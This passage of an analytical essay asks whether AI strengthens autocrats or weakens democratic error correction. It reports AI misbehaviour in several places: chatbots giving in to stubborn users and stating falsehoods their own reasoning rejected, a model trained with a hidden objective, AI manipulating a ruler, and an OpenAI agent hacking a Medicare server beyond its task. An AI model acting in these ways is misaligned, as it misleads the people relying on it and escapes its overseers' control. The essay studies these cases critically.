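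These examples show that the spiral is possible, but not how common it is. Henry Farrell himself later described the essay's arguments as "plausibility claims" in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023). A regime that knows about the problem can also work against it, for example by sending some officers to randomly chosen districts and comparing the results.

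### Training AI on censored speech

There is better evidence about how censorship affects AI. In 2021 the political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts compared software that learns which words appear in similar contexts, trained on two Chinese-language encyclopedias: Baidu Baike, which censors its articles, and Wikipedia, which is blocked in mainland China. The software trained on Baidu Baike associated words such as "democracy" with more negative terms than the software trained on Wikipedia did, and words for surveillance and the Communist Party with more positive ones. These associations also affected how programs built on the software classified news headlines as positive or negative, so a programmer could pass on the censor's opinions without having read them.

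Yang then tested whether repression makes AI worse at serving the state. People who fear punishment avoid sensitive subjects or misrepresent their views, so the AI has fewer examples of real dissent to learn from. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". He started with censorship, using 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a model that a Chinese social media company used to score posts for political sensitivity.

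According to his abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the AI became less accurate as censorship and repression increased. The loss was larger in crises, when people say what they really think and the government most wants to silence them. Farrell explains that adding more censored posts hardly helped, but adding posts that Chinese speakers had written on Twitter improved the AI significantly. Autocrats can therefore partly solve the problem by using data from people they don't control, though a government that ruled the whole world would have no such people.

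The experiment tested how well AI recognises forbidden speech, a narrower task than understanding what the public wants. Newer language models are trained on an enormous amount of uncensored text from many countries, so they probably start out much better at spotting dissent than Yang's did. They may still lag behind people trying to evade them, since users keep inventing puns, euphemisms and words that sound like banned ones (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Beijing also can't learn from foreign text what people in Henan now think of their governor.

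A regime that needs little information to stay in power can go on making terrible decisions for a long time. A reader of Farrell's post objected that China's ruling party might not need good data, because it had stayed in power since 1949 with informers and reports from local officials. That is a fair point about survival, but the party also survived the famine of 1959–61.

### Does a well-informed centre need an autocrat?

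AI will probably help the centre most with calculation. It should also help a good deal with gathering knowledge, including skills nobody has written down, though it can't collect the results of things nobody has tried. It helps least with getting people to tell the truth. The pollution monitors worked because a machine's readings could replace officials' reports, but no such machine exists for many of the things a ruler wants to know.

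Democracies can make all of these gains too. Denmark stopped sending out census forms after 1970 and now counts its people from central registers of addresses, jobs and schooling, while its voters can still remove the government. A democracy could use AI to predict tax revenue or hospital admissions just as an autocracy could. Autocrats can collect more data without consent, because privacy laws and courts stop most democracies from reading everyone's messages. But that data helps more with finding particular people than with judging a policy, which mostly takes honest answers and reliable totals.

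Openness also helped China's war on pollution. A foreign embassy embarrassed the government into improving its figures, and the new system let anyone with a phone see them. The government was less open about youth unemployment. In August 2023, after the rate had reached a record 21.3%, China's statistics bureau stopped publishing it. The bureau resumed the following January with a new method that excluded students and gave a rate of 14.9%.

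## Would a ruler with loyal AI hear the truth and act on it?

A ruler with accurate figures still needs someone to explain what they mean, and he has to listen and care. In 2026 the AI safety researcher Seth Herd argued that a capable and loyal AI would probably solve all of these problems and prevent most of the ruler's cruelty.

### The case for a secure ruler

Herd's argument is about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. He imagines that one person controls such a system, that it does what that person wants, and that no rival has anything to match it.

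In his view, past rulers did so much harm partly because frightened advisers misled them, as in the Ryazan meat campaign. He estimates that badly managed famines have killed at least ten times as many people under dictatorships as malice has. Rulers also had good reason to be brutal to anyone who might take their throne, because a deposed monarch might see his family tortured to death. And because rulers needed their subjects' labour, they had a reason to exploit them.

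A loyal superintelligence would tell a ruler the truth when asked and remove the threat of overthrow. It would also produce so much wealth that the ruler could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself. Herd believes that most people wish others more good than harm, and that they behave best when they are safe. Over decades or centuries, the ruler would hear criticism, discuss it with an honest adviser and probably become a better person.

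Herd puts the chance of a good or very good long-term outcome at 90–99%, and the chance that the person in control is truly horrible at 1–10%. These are personal judgements, and he says his uncertainty is large and he wouldn't bet the future on them. He thinks the early years could be rough. He would prefer that nobody build superintelligence until people understand it better, and he defends one-person control mainly because he thinks giving such AI to everyone would be more dangerous.

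### Why AI systems flatter their users

Herd's ruler needs an AI that tells him the truth, but today's systems are prone to sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. This comes largely from how developers train them. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and developers adjust the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The chatbot therefore learns to agree with people if they tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

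Training a chatbot on people's choices can turn their mild preference for flattery into the chatbot's strong habit. Suppose people choose a flattering answer over a candid one 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. In the standard mathematical treatment, a parameter β sets how heavily training penalises the chatbot for departing from its original behaviour. Complete training multiplies the chatbot's original odds of flattering by 1.5^(1/β). If β is 0.1, the odds are multiplied by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so a chatbot that flattered half the time before training would do so 98% of the time afterwards.

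The inspector in Prendergast's model has little to fear but still has much the same incentive to flatter as a frightened official, so replacing officials with an AI that feels no fear doesn't by itself end the flattery.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model praised even users' terrible ideas. The company partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes that OpenAI later trained GPT-5 with a reward aimed against sycophancy. Developers can therefore train models against sycophancy if they want to.

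Users may not want AI to tell them the truth. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that Myra Cheng and colleagues found in a study of advice about personal conflicts that AI systems endorse users' actions more often than humans do, even when those actions are unsafe or unethical. In the team's experiments, people who discussed a quarrel with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. Yet they trusted that model more and rated its answers as better.

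### How long current models hold out

A ruler who dislikes an AI's answer can keep insisting. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when a user keeps disagreeing for up to 25 turns. It used 100 questions that assume something false and 100 requests for advice that assume a stereotype is true. Another AI played a user who never changes his mind, choosing one of 24 tactics each turn and responding to what the model had just said. *SPINE* counted a model as giving in only if it asserted the false claim in its own voice as a general truth.

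| Model | Gave in on false facts by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Gave in on stereotypes by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include the 2% to 8% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly even at the start.

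In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. DeepSeek's model correctly maintained that they detect metal until the twelfth turn, when it agreed with the user. Its written reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. When models gave in and Tang and colleagues could see their reasoning, it still contained the right answer in 50–89% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question.

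More knowledge alone would not have prevented these failures, and training seems to matter more. Tang and colleagues suggest that models resist stereotypes better because developers train them not to endorse prejudice, but nobody trains them to defend a fact against a stubborn user. Emotional appeals worked best, weakening the model's position 44% of the time, compared with 20% for faulty logic. An angry or hurt ruler might therefore get worse advice than a calm one.

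The test is deliberately harsh. DeepSeek's model gave in on 50% of false facts by the fifth turn, but on only 20% when the researchers used a fixed script of objections. Stronger models may resist for longer. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the answers, including its own, although a human checker agreed with 88% of its verdicts in a sample.

A ruler's technicians could test a model before he uses it, but they would have to test the exact version he gets. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared four models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts in the consumer app and through the interface that programmers use. One of its measures is whether a model, when given each side's account of the same quarrel, agrees with whoever is telling the story. If two rival ministers consulted a model that did this, both could believe it agreed with them.

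### How flattery misleads a careful reasoner

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that even a perfectly rational person can fail to see through flattery, so a clever ruler might fail too.

To apply their model to a ruler, suppose he thinks a neighbouring country is equally likely to resist an invasion or surrender, when in fact it would resist. In each round, he voices one of these opinions, with a probability equal to his belief in it. His adviser then looks at two new pieces of evidence and tells him about one. Each piece points to the truth with probability 0.6 and away from it with probability 0.4. An impartial adviser picks at random, while a flattering one picks whichever piece better supports what the ruler has just said.

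The ruler, who assumes that the adviser is impartial, updates his belief by Bayes' rule, so each report multiplies his odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 in the direction it points. Being 99% sure means odds of 99 to 1, and 1.5¹² is about 130, so he becomes 99% sure that the neighbours will surrender once misleading reports outnumber accurate ones by 12.

Now suppose the adviser always flatters but never lies. If the ruler has just said, wrongly, that the neighbours will surrender, the adviser can find a misleading piece of evidence to support him with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If the ruler has said they will resist, he hears a misleading report only when both pieces of evidence are misleading, which has probability 0.4² = 0.16. At first the ruler voices each opinion half the time, so 40% of the reports mislead him, the same as with an impartial adviser. But once misleading reports outnumber accurate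 ones by three, he is 77% sure the neighbours will surrender, and the next report is more likely to mislead him than to correct him. Given enough rounds, he becomes 99% sure they will surrender about 15% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time with an impartial adviser.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of flattery. Even a chatbot that flattered in a tenth of its replies made users significantly more likely to become certain of a falsehood than an impartial one did, whether or not it could invent evidence. When the chatbot always flattered and could invent evidence, nothing true reached the users, so they ended up believing whichever opinion they had voiced first, and half became certain of the falsehood.

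The researchers then modelled a user who suspects flattery and estimates from the replies how common it is. This user did much better, especially against a chatbot that flattered most of the time, because frequent flattery was easier to detect. Moderate flattery still misled some suspicious users. A chatbot that selectively presented true facts misled them more often than one that invented evidence, probably because selection is harder to detect. Reducing sycophancy without eliminating it could therefore make it more dangerous to a wary ruler, who would be less likely to notice it.

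No humans took part in these simulations. The simulated users also had no other source of information, whereas a ruler can send someone to look. If his adviser doesn't lie, the ruler could escape the trap entirely by always asking to see both pieces of evidence. But real questions about foreign armies involve thousands of pieces of evidence, and someone has to choose which ones he sees.

### Would a ruler ask for flattery?

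Herd accepts that current AI is highly sycophantic and expects the next systems to be too. But he argues that an AI can't devise superhuman strategies and inventions unless it can tell truth from imagination, so an AI that flattered without recognising it would hardly count as superintelligent. A ruler would therefore get flattery from a superintelligence only by asking for it. Unlike ordinary self-deception, asking would be a deliberate act that the ruler would remember, and Herd thinks the kind of person who seizes power would see it as weakness.

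This is a good reason to expect a superintelligence to have accurate information, but a weaker reason to expect it to pass that information on. The models in Tang and colleagues' test often worked out the right answer and then gave the wrong one. An AI needs a true picture of the world to succeed at its tasks, but it will report accurately to its owner only if its training rewards accuracy. Developers able to build a superintelligence might well be able to ensure accurate reports too, if their customer wanted them.

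A ruler can also get flattery without asking for it. He might try three systems and keep the one whose manner he likes best. His staff might adjust the system after a bad week, because they have to deal with him when he is angry. Herd partly concedes the point. He notes that leaders attract human flatterers and that people avoid anyone who raises painful questions, and he expects this will lead some leaders to order their AI to flatter them.

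Herd developed his argument in a debate with a writer who goes by cousin_it, who thinks rulers have always wanted yes-men and would never accept a candid AI. As evidence, cousin_it cites the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict the government. The demand does suggest that governments dislike an AI that can refuse them, but it doesn't show that officials wanted false reports, because it concerned what the AI would agree to do.

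Loyalty is also ambiguous. Suppose a drunken ruler orders the shelling of a rebellious city, and his AI predicts that he will regret it in the morning. An AI that follows his orders will shell the city, while one that serves his considered wishes will refuse. Herd's argument depends on the second kind, but a ruler may find it hard to tell its refusal from disobedience. If he worries about losing control, he will probably choose the AI that follows orders.

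### Would security make a ruler kinder?

The debate also covered rulers' motives. cousin_it points out that Leopold II treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly, and concludes that how badly a ruler treats people depends mostly on how much power he has over them. Herd answers that Leopold wanted rubber, and a ruler with superintelligence would need nobody's labour. But cousin_it argues that being useless to the powerful is no protection, since the early United States had no need of Native Americans. It did want their land, though, which a ruler with unlimited resources might not. Even a well-meaning ruler could impose his religion on everyone, or decide that he preferred new creatures of his own design.

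Herd's best point is that generosity would cost the ruler little. If AI made a country a thousand times richer and the ruler gave away 1%, everyone else would share ten times what the whole country had before. cousin_it doubts that he would give even that much, because rich societies could already easily prevent a lot of homelessness but don't. If several such rulers competed, the ones who gave away the least would have the most left to fight the others.

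Some readers questioned whether a safe ruler would improve at all. One argued that comfort makes people complacent, because people often make moral progress in response to hardship and events they didn't choose. The reader compared the ruler to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and faces a challenge only when he requests one. A secure ruler doesn't have to seek criticism, and he has plenty of more enjoyable things to do.

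The same reader took Herd to be assuming that the ruler has a small chance each day of asking for help to become a better person. If that chance is 0.1%, there is a 97% chance that he asks within ten years. But he might first make a request that prevents him from ever asking, such as an order never to bring him criticism again. If the daily chance of that is 0.3%, the chance that he asks for help first is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 25%.

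Herd replied that the ruler wouldn't need to change his values. He would only have to care about others slightly more than he wanted them to suffer, and tell his AI to make their lives better. Herd's essay instead claimed that the ruler would grow wiser over time. The reply avoids the objection about complacency, but the outcome then depends entirely on who gets the power, and Herd accepts that malevolent people are over-represented among the powerful.

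Another reader observed that many people who are already safe still worry about what others think of them, so a ruler might control the culture to keep himself admired. Herd thought this was a fair concern but expected the simplest way to be admired would be to give people what they want.

The AI's framing might also steer the ruler. An adviser that points out contradictions in his moral views will push him in one direction, and one that recommends Confucius or the Bible will push him in another, even if both say only true things. Herd expects that most people, after long reflection, would want freedom and well-being for everyone while keeping a large share of resources for their own projects. A ruler might reach this conclusion because reflection leads there, or because the people who built his AI happened to believe it.

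### Why history can't settle the question

No ruler has ever been fully secure. Even the most powerful needed soldiers and officials, could be overthrown, and eventually died. The cruelty of past dictators could therefore have come from either power itself or the fear of losing it.

Some indirect evidence supports each side. In Egorov and Sonin's model, rulers who expect to survive losing office have less reason to kill their rivals and can afford abler advisers, which supports Herd. But in experiments by See and colleagues, people who had just written about having power took less advice, which suggests that power can make people worse listeners even when nobody is threatening them. Neither finding comes from anyone with absolute power, and the effects might weaken, grow or reverse in that case.

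Better evidence would require a fully secure ruler, and if he turned out badly, nobody could remove him. With so little evidence, Herd's range of 90–99% seems too narrow, and the pessimists can't justify a confident number either.

### Advice that favours the AI's maker

An AI can be honest about most things and still favour the company that built it. 80,000 Hours describes a fictional council whose economic models predict collapse whenever it threatens its supplier's merger, which shows how valuable this bias could be to the company. Real systems have already favoured their owners, apparently without anyone planning it. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, searched for Musk's posts before answering some controversial questions. xAI said the model had searched to find out what the company or Musk might think, and it changed the model's instructions.

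Slight bias in an AI's advice is hard to detect from a few decisions. Suppose a ruler asks his AI to choose between its maker and an equally good rival for each of 20 contracts, and it picks its maker 60% of the time. The maker would typically win 12. An unbiased adviser would give the maker at least 12 about a quarter of the time by luck, so the ruler would have little reason to be suspicious. With 100 contracts, the maker would typically win 60, and an unbiased adviser would give it at least that many only about 3% of the time. A ruler might award enough contracts to notice this bias, but he will decide on too few wars to notice a similar bias in advice about them.

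Inspecting the system itself may work better. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only ask it questions, failed. A ruler who buys a finished system will be in the fourth team's position unless the maker gives him the model's internals and training data. Even then, he has to trust the engineers who examine them for him. He could also compare systems from several companies, as long as he hasn't put them all under one management.

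### One person to manipulate

Herd assumes that the AI is loyal. In 2018 Yuval Noah Harari thought that AI might give dictatorships a decisive advantage, but he has since warned that it could also turn dictators into puppets. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he notes that the greatest danger to autocrats has usually come from their own subordinates. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the press and large companies, while in an autocracy it would only have to manipulate "a single paranoid individual".

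In *Nexus* (2024), Harari gives the example of the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to the island of Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what information reached him. Sejanus became the most powerful man in Rome. According to the ancient historian Josephus, Sejanus fell after Tiberius's sister-in-law sent a trusted slave to Capri with a letter of warning. If an AI handled all of a ruler's messages, such a letter might not arrive.

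The value of having many centres of power depends on how independent they are. Suppose an AI needs to win over five institutions, any of which can block it, and has a 50% chance with each. If the institutions decide independently, its chance of winning over all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If all five take their advice from the same system and it persuades either all of them or none, the chance is still 50%.

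A paranoid ruler may also be harder to manipulate than Harari suggests. In remarks published on archive.tw's *Yuval Noah Harari*, Harari says that the only thing missing for a takeover is enough trust in the algorithm among the people at the top. They may come to rely on it anyway. According to Infobae's *Yuval Noah Harari advirtió que la IA será cada vez más capaz* (2026), he expects that AI could make finance so complicated that in about ten years, rulers in a crisis would do what it indicated without understanding why.

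A ruler with loyal AI faces a new version of the dictator's dilemma. He will ignore much of the truth it gives him if he distrusts it, but if he trusts it completely, he will believe it when it is wrong, and whoever controls the AI will also control him.

### What loyal AI could repair

Suppose a ruler exports grain during a famine. If he does it out of ignorance, a loyal and honest AI could tell him that the granaries are empty. If he is incompetent, it could show him that imported food would arrive too late, provided he is willing to follow the reasoning. If he doesn't mind people starving, it would help him export more grain.

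Suppose ignorance and poor reasoning cause 60% of a ruler's disastrous decisions, his AI gives him an accurate account 90% of the time, and he acts on that account half the time. The AI then prevents 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 27%, of the disasters. If the AI were always accurate, it would prevent only 30%, but if the ruler always acted on what it told him, it would prevent 54%. The other 40% of disasters come from his aims, which might get worse.

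The Great Leap Forward involved all of these problems. AI with satellite images could have exposed the invented harvests, and quicker measurements would have let planners adjust the grain quotas. But Mao dismissed the defence minister who raised the possibility of famine, and it would have been even easier for him to switch off an AI that gave the same warning.

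## Does AI also weaken democratic decision-making?

Nobody could make Mao change course. In a democracy, voters, courts and legislators can often make a leader change course, but AI will affect them too. The fair comparison is therefore between an autocracy with AI and a democracy with AI. Democracies correct mistakes when people find out about them and can force the government to respond, and AI could weaken both steps.

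### Invented citizens

Governments often ask the public to comment on proposed rules. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all websites alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that one college student had sent under invented names.

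Fake messages from the public used to be easier to spot because many shared the same wording, but a language model can write each one differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health programme for the poor. His comments made up more than half of the total, and people who read a sample could not tell which were his. In an experiment by Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, American state legislators answered about 17% of emails written by people and 15% of those written by AI.

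Suppose 1,000 people write to a council about a new road, and 700 of them support it. If an opponent adds 2,000 fake letters, 77% of the letters will be against the road. Officials who suspect this may ignore all the letters, and then the 1,000 real people have no influence. A ruler is equally ignorant of public opinion when people hide their real views, which is called preference falsification. Here the citizens have said what they think, but officials can't tell which letters are theirs.

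Officials can avoid the problem by checking identities or interviewing a random sample in person. Online surveys are less safe. In 2025, Sean Westwood showed that an AI agent could pass 99.8% of the checks meant to catch careless or automated respondents.

### Can AI out-argue people?

AI can also change what real citizens think. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell people whether their partner was an AI or a human.

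The human persuaders had strong reasons to try hard. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and could win up to £1,000. Some later received coaching that included practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place.

| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in points, compared with a non-political chat |
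|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 12.9 |

The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. People were bad at noticing false claims, which were about as persuasive as true ones.

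In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21p, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7p.

Most of the effect wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 of them rated the policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect and the effect on donations were no longer detectable.

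These experiments don't show that AI can swing an election, because nobody measured votes and the participants were paid volunteers who heard only one side. If a campaign got one voter in twenty to have such a conversation, and each was still 1.9 points more favourable months later, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.1 points. This might matter in a very close race, but a rival campaign could do the same. Hause Lin and colleagues came closer to real elections in 2025, when they had chatbots argue for candidates. Likely Trump voters moved about 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and the shifts in Canada and Poland were about 10 points, but the researchers again measured stated preferences rather than votes.

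Tailoring messages to each person seems to matter less than many people feared. In an earlier study of almost 77,000 people, Hackenburg and other researchers found that tailoring added less than a point on average.

If rival campaigns use equally good AI, their efforts may mostly cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer opponents. But they point out that the companies supplying the AI could decide which positions it will argue for. This would give those companies influence even if everyone had equal access.

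### Relying on the same few systems

Rose Hadshar calls a broader version of this danger "epistemic interference", meaning that AI makes it harder for people to understand what is happening and respond. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, she described several ways this could happen. Events might move too fast for people to follow. Large companies and governments might have much better data and AI than anyone trying to check on them. Or powerful people might deliberately bias the systems that everyone else uses to learn about the world. She worries particularly about journalists and judges, because they are closer to the decisions than most voters.

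Hadshar's interviewer objected that people already distrust AI and wouldn't believe what a chatbot told them about its own maker. Hadshar agreed that if AI became blatantly unreliable, people might stop using it, which would limit the damage. She was more worried about a bias too slight to drive anyone away. She doesn't think any of this is inevitable, since AI should also make it easier to check facts.

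Honest errors can also do a lot of damage if everyone shares them. In 2025 journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers that four popular AI assistants gave to questions about the news, and found a significant problem in 45% of them. Newer models may well do better, but if most voters consult the same assistant, they will tend to make the same mistakes, like the voters who copied one television commentator.

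### When a government doesn't need its citizens

People who know about a mistake still have to make the government fix it. Elections are one way to do that, but citizens have also had leverage because governments have depended on their work, taxes and military service.

von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews research on why elites gave ordinary people the vote. As incomes became more equal, the rich had less to fear from voters who wanted to redistribute wealth, especially if they could move their money abroad. Rulers also needed large armies and higher taxes to fight wars, and offered political rights in return. Britain gave the vote to almost all men and many women in 1918, after millions had served in the First World War. Finally, industry needed educated workers, which gave those workers bargaining power. He is more sceptical of the idea that rulers gave way because they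 feared armed revolt.

Democracy then lasted, on this account, because democracies had stronger economies, won more wars and made better use of information. (The evidence for the first two is weaker than he suggests.)

Automation could undermine all of these conditions. Drones could replace conscripts, AI could replace educated workers, and AI's owners could become rich enough to have much more to lose from redistribution. Von Knebel thinks democracy's advantage in handling information is the most likely to disappear, though getting better at processing it centrally wouldn't by itself make people tell an autocrat the truth.

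People don't always lose the vote when a government stops needing them for one purpose. The United States ended conscription in 1973 and Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, and both remained democracies. But both still needed their citizens to work and pay taxes. Income and payroll taxes on individuals bring in more than four-fifths of US federal revenue.

Suppose a government gets 80 of every 100 dollars of its revenue from workers. A general strike that halves those payments costs it 40 dollars. If AI companies instead pay 80 dollars and workers only 20, the same strike costs the government 10, and it has more reason to worry about what the AI companies want.

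Some writers call this the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse that seems to afflict countries with a lot of oil. By Hadshar's rough figures, oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway may have stayed democratic because it had strong institutions before it found oil, in which case today's democracies might survive automation too. Or the reason may be that oil was never most of its revenue. Hadshar expects AI to provide nearly all revenue eventually, so Norway's example would then be much less reassuring. There are too few oil states to tell which explanation is right.

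Elections could continue even if they no longer decided much. Hadshar imagines party insiders using biased AI to pick candidates the technology companies like, while the candidates compete to offer voters the largest handouts. Voters could still remove the government, but a mistaken foreign policy would persist because no serious candidate opposed it.

Retired and unemployed people have votes, and governments look after them, so economic usefulness isn't the only thing that protects people. Hadshar accepts this but doesn't want to rely on the goodwill of whoever is in charge. She is also describing a future in which AI can do almost all valuable work. If AI stopped improving now, she would not be very worried about extreme concentration of power. Because manual jobs are harder to automate, she thinks manual workers might gain bargaining power for a while and could use it to strengthen institutions.

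### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its task was to research medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from another health agency, it found a way to run commands on Medicare's statistics server, and read program files and unpublished data there. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

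Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that a minister later released to parliament. The break-in happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review that came after news that the company's agents had hacked the technology firm Hugging Face. On 10 September the team emailed the public tip-off address of the agency that runs Medicare. Staff found the message a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

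The news took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI knew for at least 29 of those days before telling anyone in the Australian government, which then took nine days to pass the news on.

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

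Both explanations are believable, and neither involves fear of a ruler. But companies also have an obvious motive to delay embarrassing news, and outsiders can't tell how much that motive mattered.

Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. When President Trump dismissed his chief labour statistician, other people had their own employment figures, but only people at OpenAI, the company responsible, knew about the breach. The press and parliament couldn't ask about it until the company told someone.

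Outside scrutiny worked much better after that. OpenAI promised to report incidents before it fully understood them, and it told the state government of New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours. In November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said Australia would require AI companies to report such incidents and would set up a regulator that could impose large penalties. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) says he plans to introduce the law in 2027. The European Union already requires reports of serious incidents within 15 days, or two days for the worst, but as of September the United States had no comparable law, according to Fortune (2026).

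The Australian government was not fully open either. It published its review's recommendations but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). This is only one incident, and apparently not a very harmful one, but it suggests that voluntary disclosure is a poor way to correct errors, even when the company eventually tells the truth.

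### The Habermas Machine

AI could also help citizens make better decisions together. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), using a Google DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. One AI model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system then chooses a statement by simulated vote. The members criticise it, and the system writes a new version.

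The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and independent judges also rated the AI's statements clearer and fairer. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points. The revised statements incorporated minority objections while keeping to the majority's position. Groups also moved closer to agreement in an online assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

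The human mediators were other participants who could earn a bonus for writing well, so nobody knows how the AI would compare with trained professionals. The system also doesn't check facts. If one member of a group says that a dam is unsafe, the others need to find out whether he is right, and a statement that everyone can accept may only hide the disagreement. Whoever runs the system could also influence the result. When several drafts have almost equal support, the system could always choose the one the government prefers, and probably nobody would notice.

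Governments have tried AI-assisted deliberation on a larger scale. In 2024 Taiwan's government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, and about 450 people then discussed online scams in small groups over video, with AI assistance. The legislature passed a law against such scams a few months later. In 2025 nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed about 4,000 ideas for the area's future and voted on each other's proposals, while AI sorted and summarised the ideas. Well over half the ideas had at least 80% support.

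These trials show that AI can help officials listen to many more people, but not that it leads to better decisions. Neither trial had a comparison group without AI, and the people in Kentucky had chosen to take part. Using AI may also discourage some people from participating. In a survey experiment in Germany, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that people were less willing to join a discussion if AI was running it.

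### Helping legislators and auditors

AI may be most useful to people whose job is to find mistakes. Suppose 20 of a government's 10,000 contracts are fraudulent and its auditors have time to read 200. If they choose at random, they will find 0.4 fraudulent contracts on average. If a program selects 200 contracts that include half of the fraudulent ones, they can find ten. Brazil's federal audit court uses a program called Alice to scan tender notices in this way, though dishonest officials will presumably learn what it flags.

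Legislators and journalists have similar tools. Staff in the US House of Representatives can use software that shows how a bill would change existing law. In California, the news organisation CalMatters uses AI to transcribe legislative hearings and combines the transcripts with records of votes and donations. Its reporters found that Democratic legislators voted "no" less than 1% of the time and often avoided recording a vote.

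But AI can also make scrutiny worse. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee for an independent review of the computer system that penalises Australian job seekers. Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report* describes how Deloitte had used AI to help write the report, which cited sources that didn't exist. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, was able to notice the errors because the government had published the report and he knew the subject well enough to check it without relying on AI.

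### What would keep error correction working?

Better scrutiny can't make up for a large loss of citizens' leverage over their government. Suppose people have a 60% chance each year of exposing a bad policy, and exposing it has a 50% chance of forcing the government to change it. The chance of correction is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30% a year, so the policy lasts a little over three years on average. Now suppose AI raises the chance of exposure to 90%, but because the government needs its citizens less, exposure forces a change only 20% of the time. The chance of correction falls to 18% a year, and the policy lasts more than five years on average. If exposure still forced a change half the time, the policy would last just over two years.

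To keep the first probability high, a democracy needs people who can find things out without waiting for a company or ministry to tell them. Reporting laws help, but inspectors also need the power to examine an AI company's records themselves. Newspapers, courts and legislatures need information from more than one provider.

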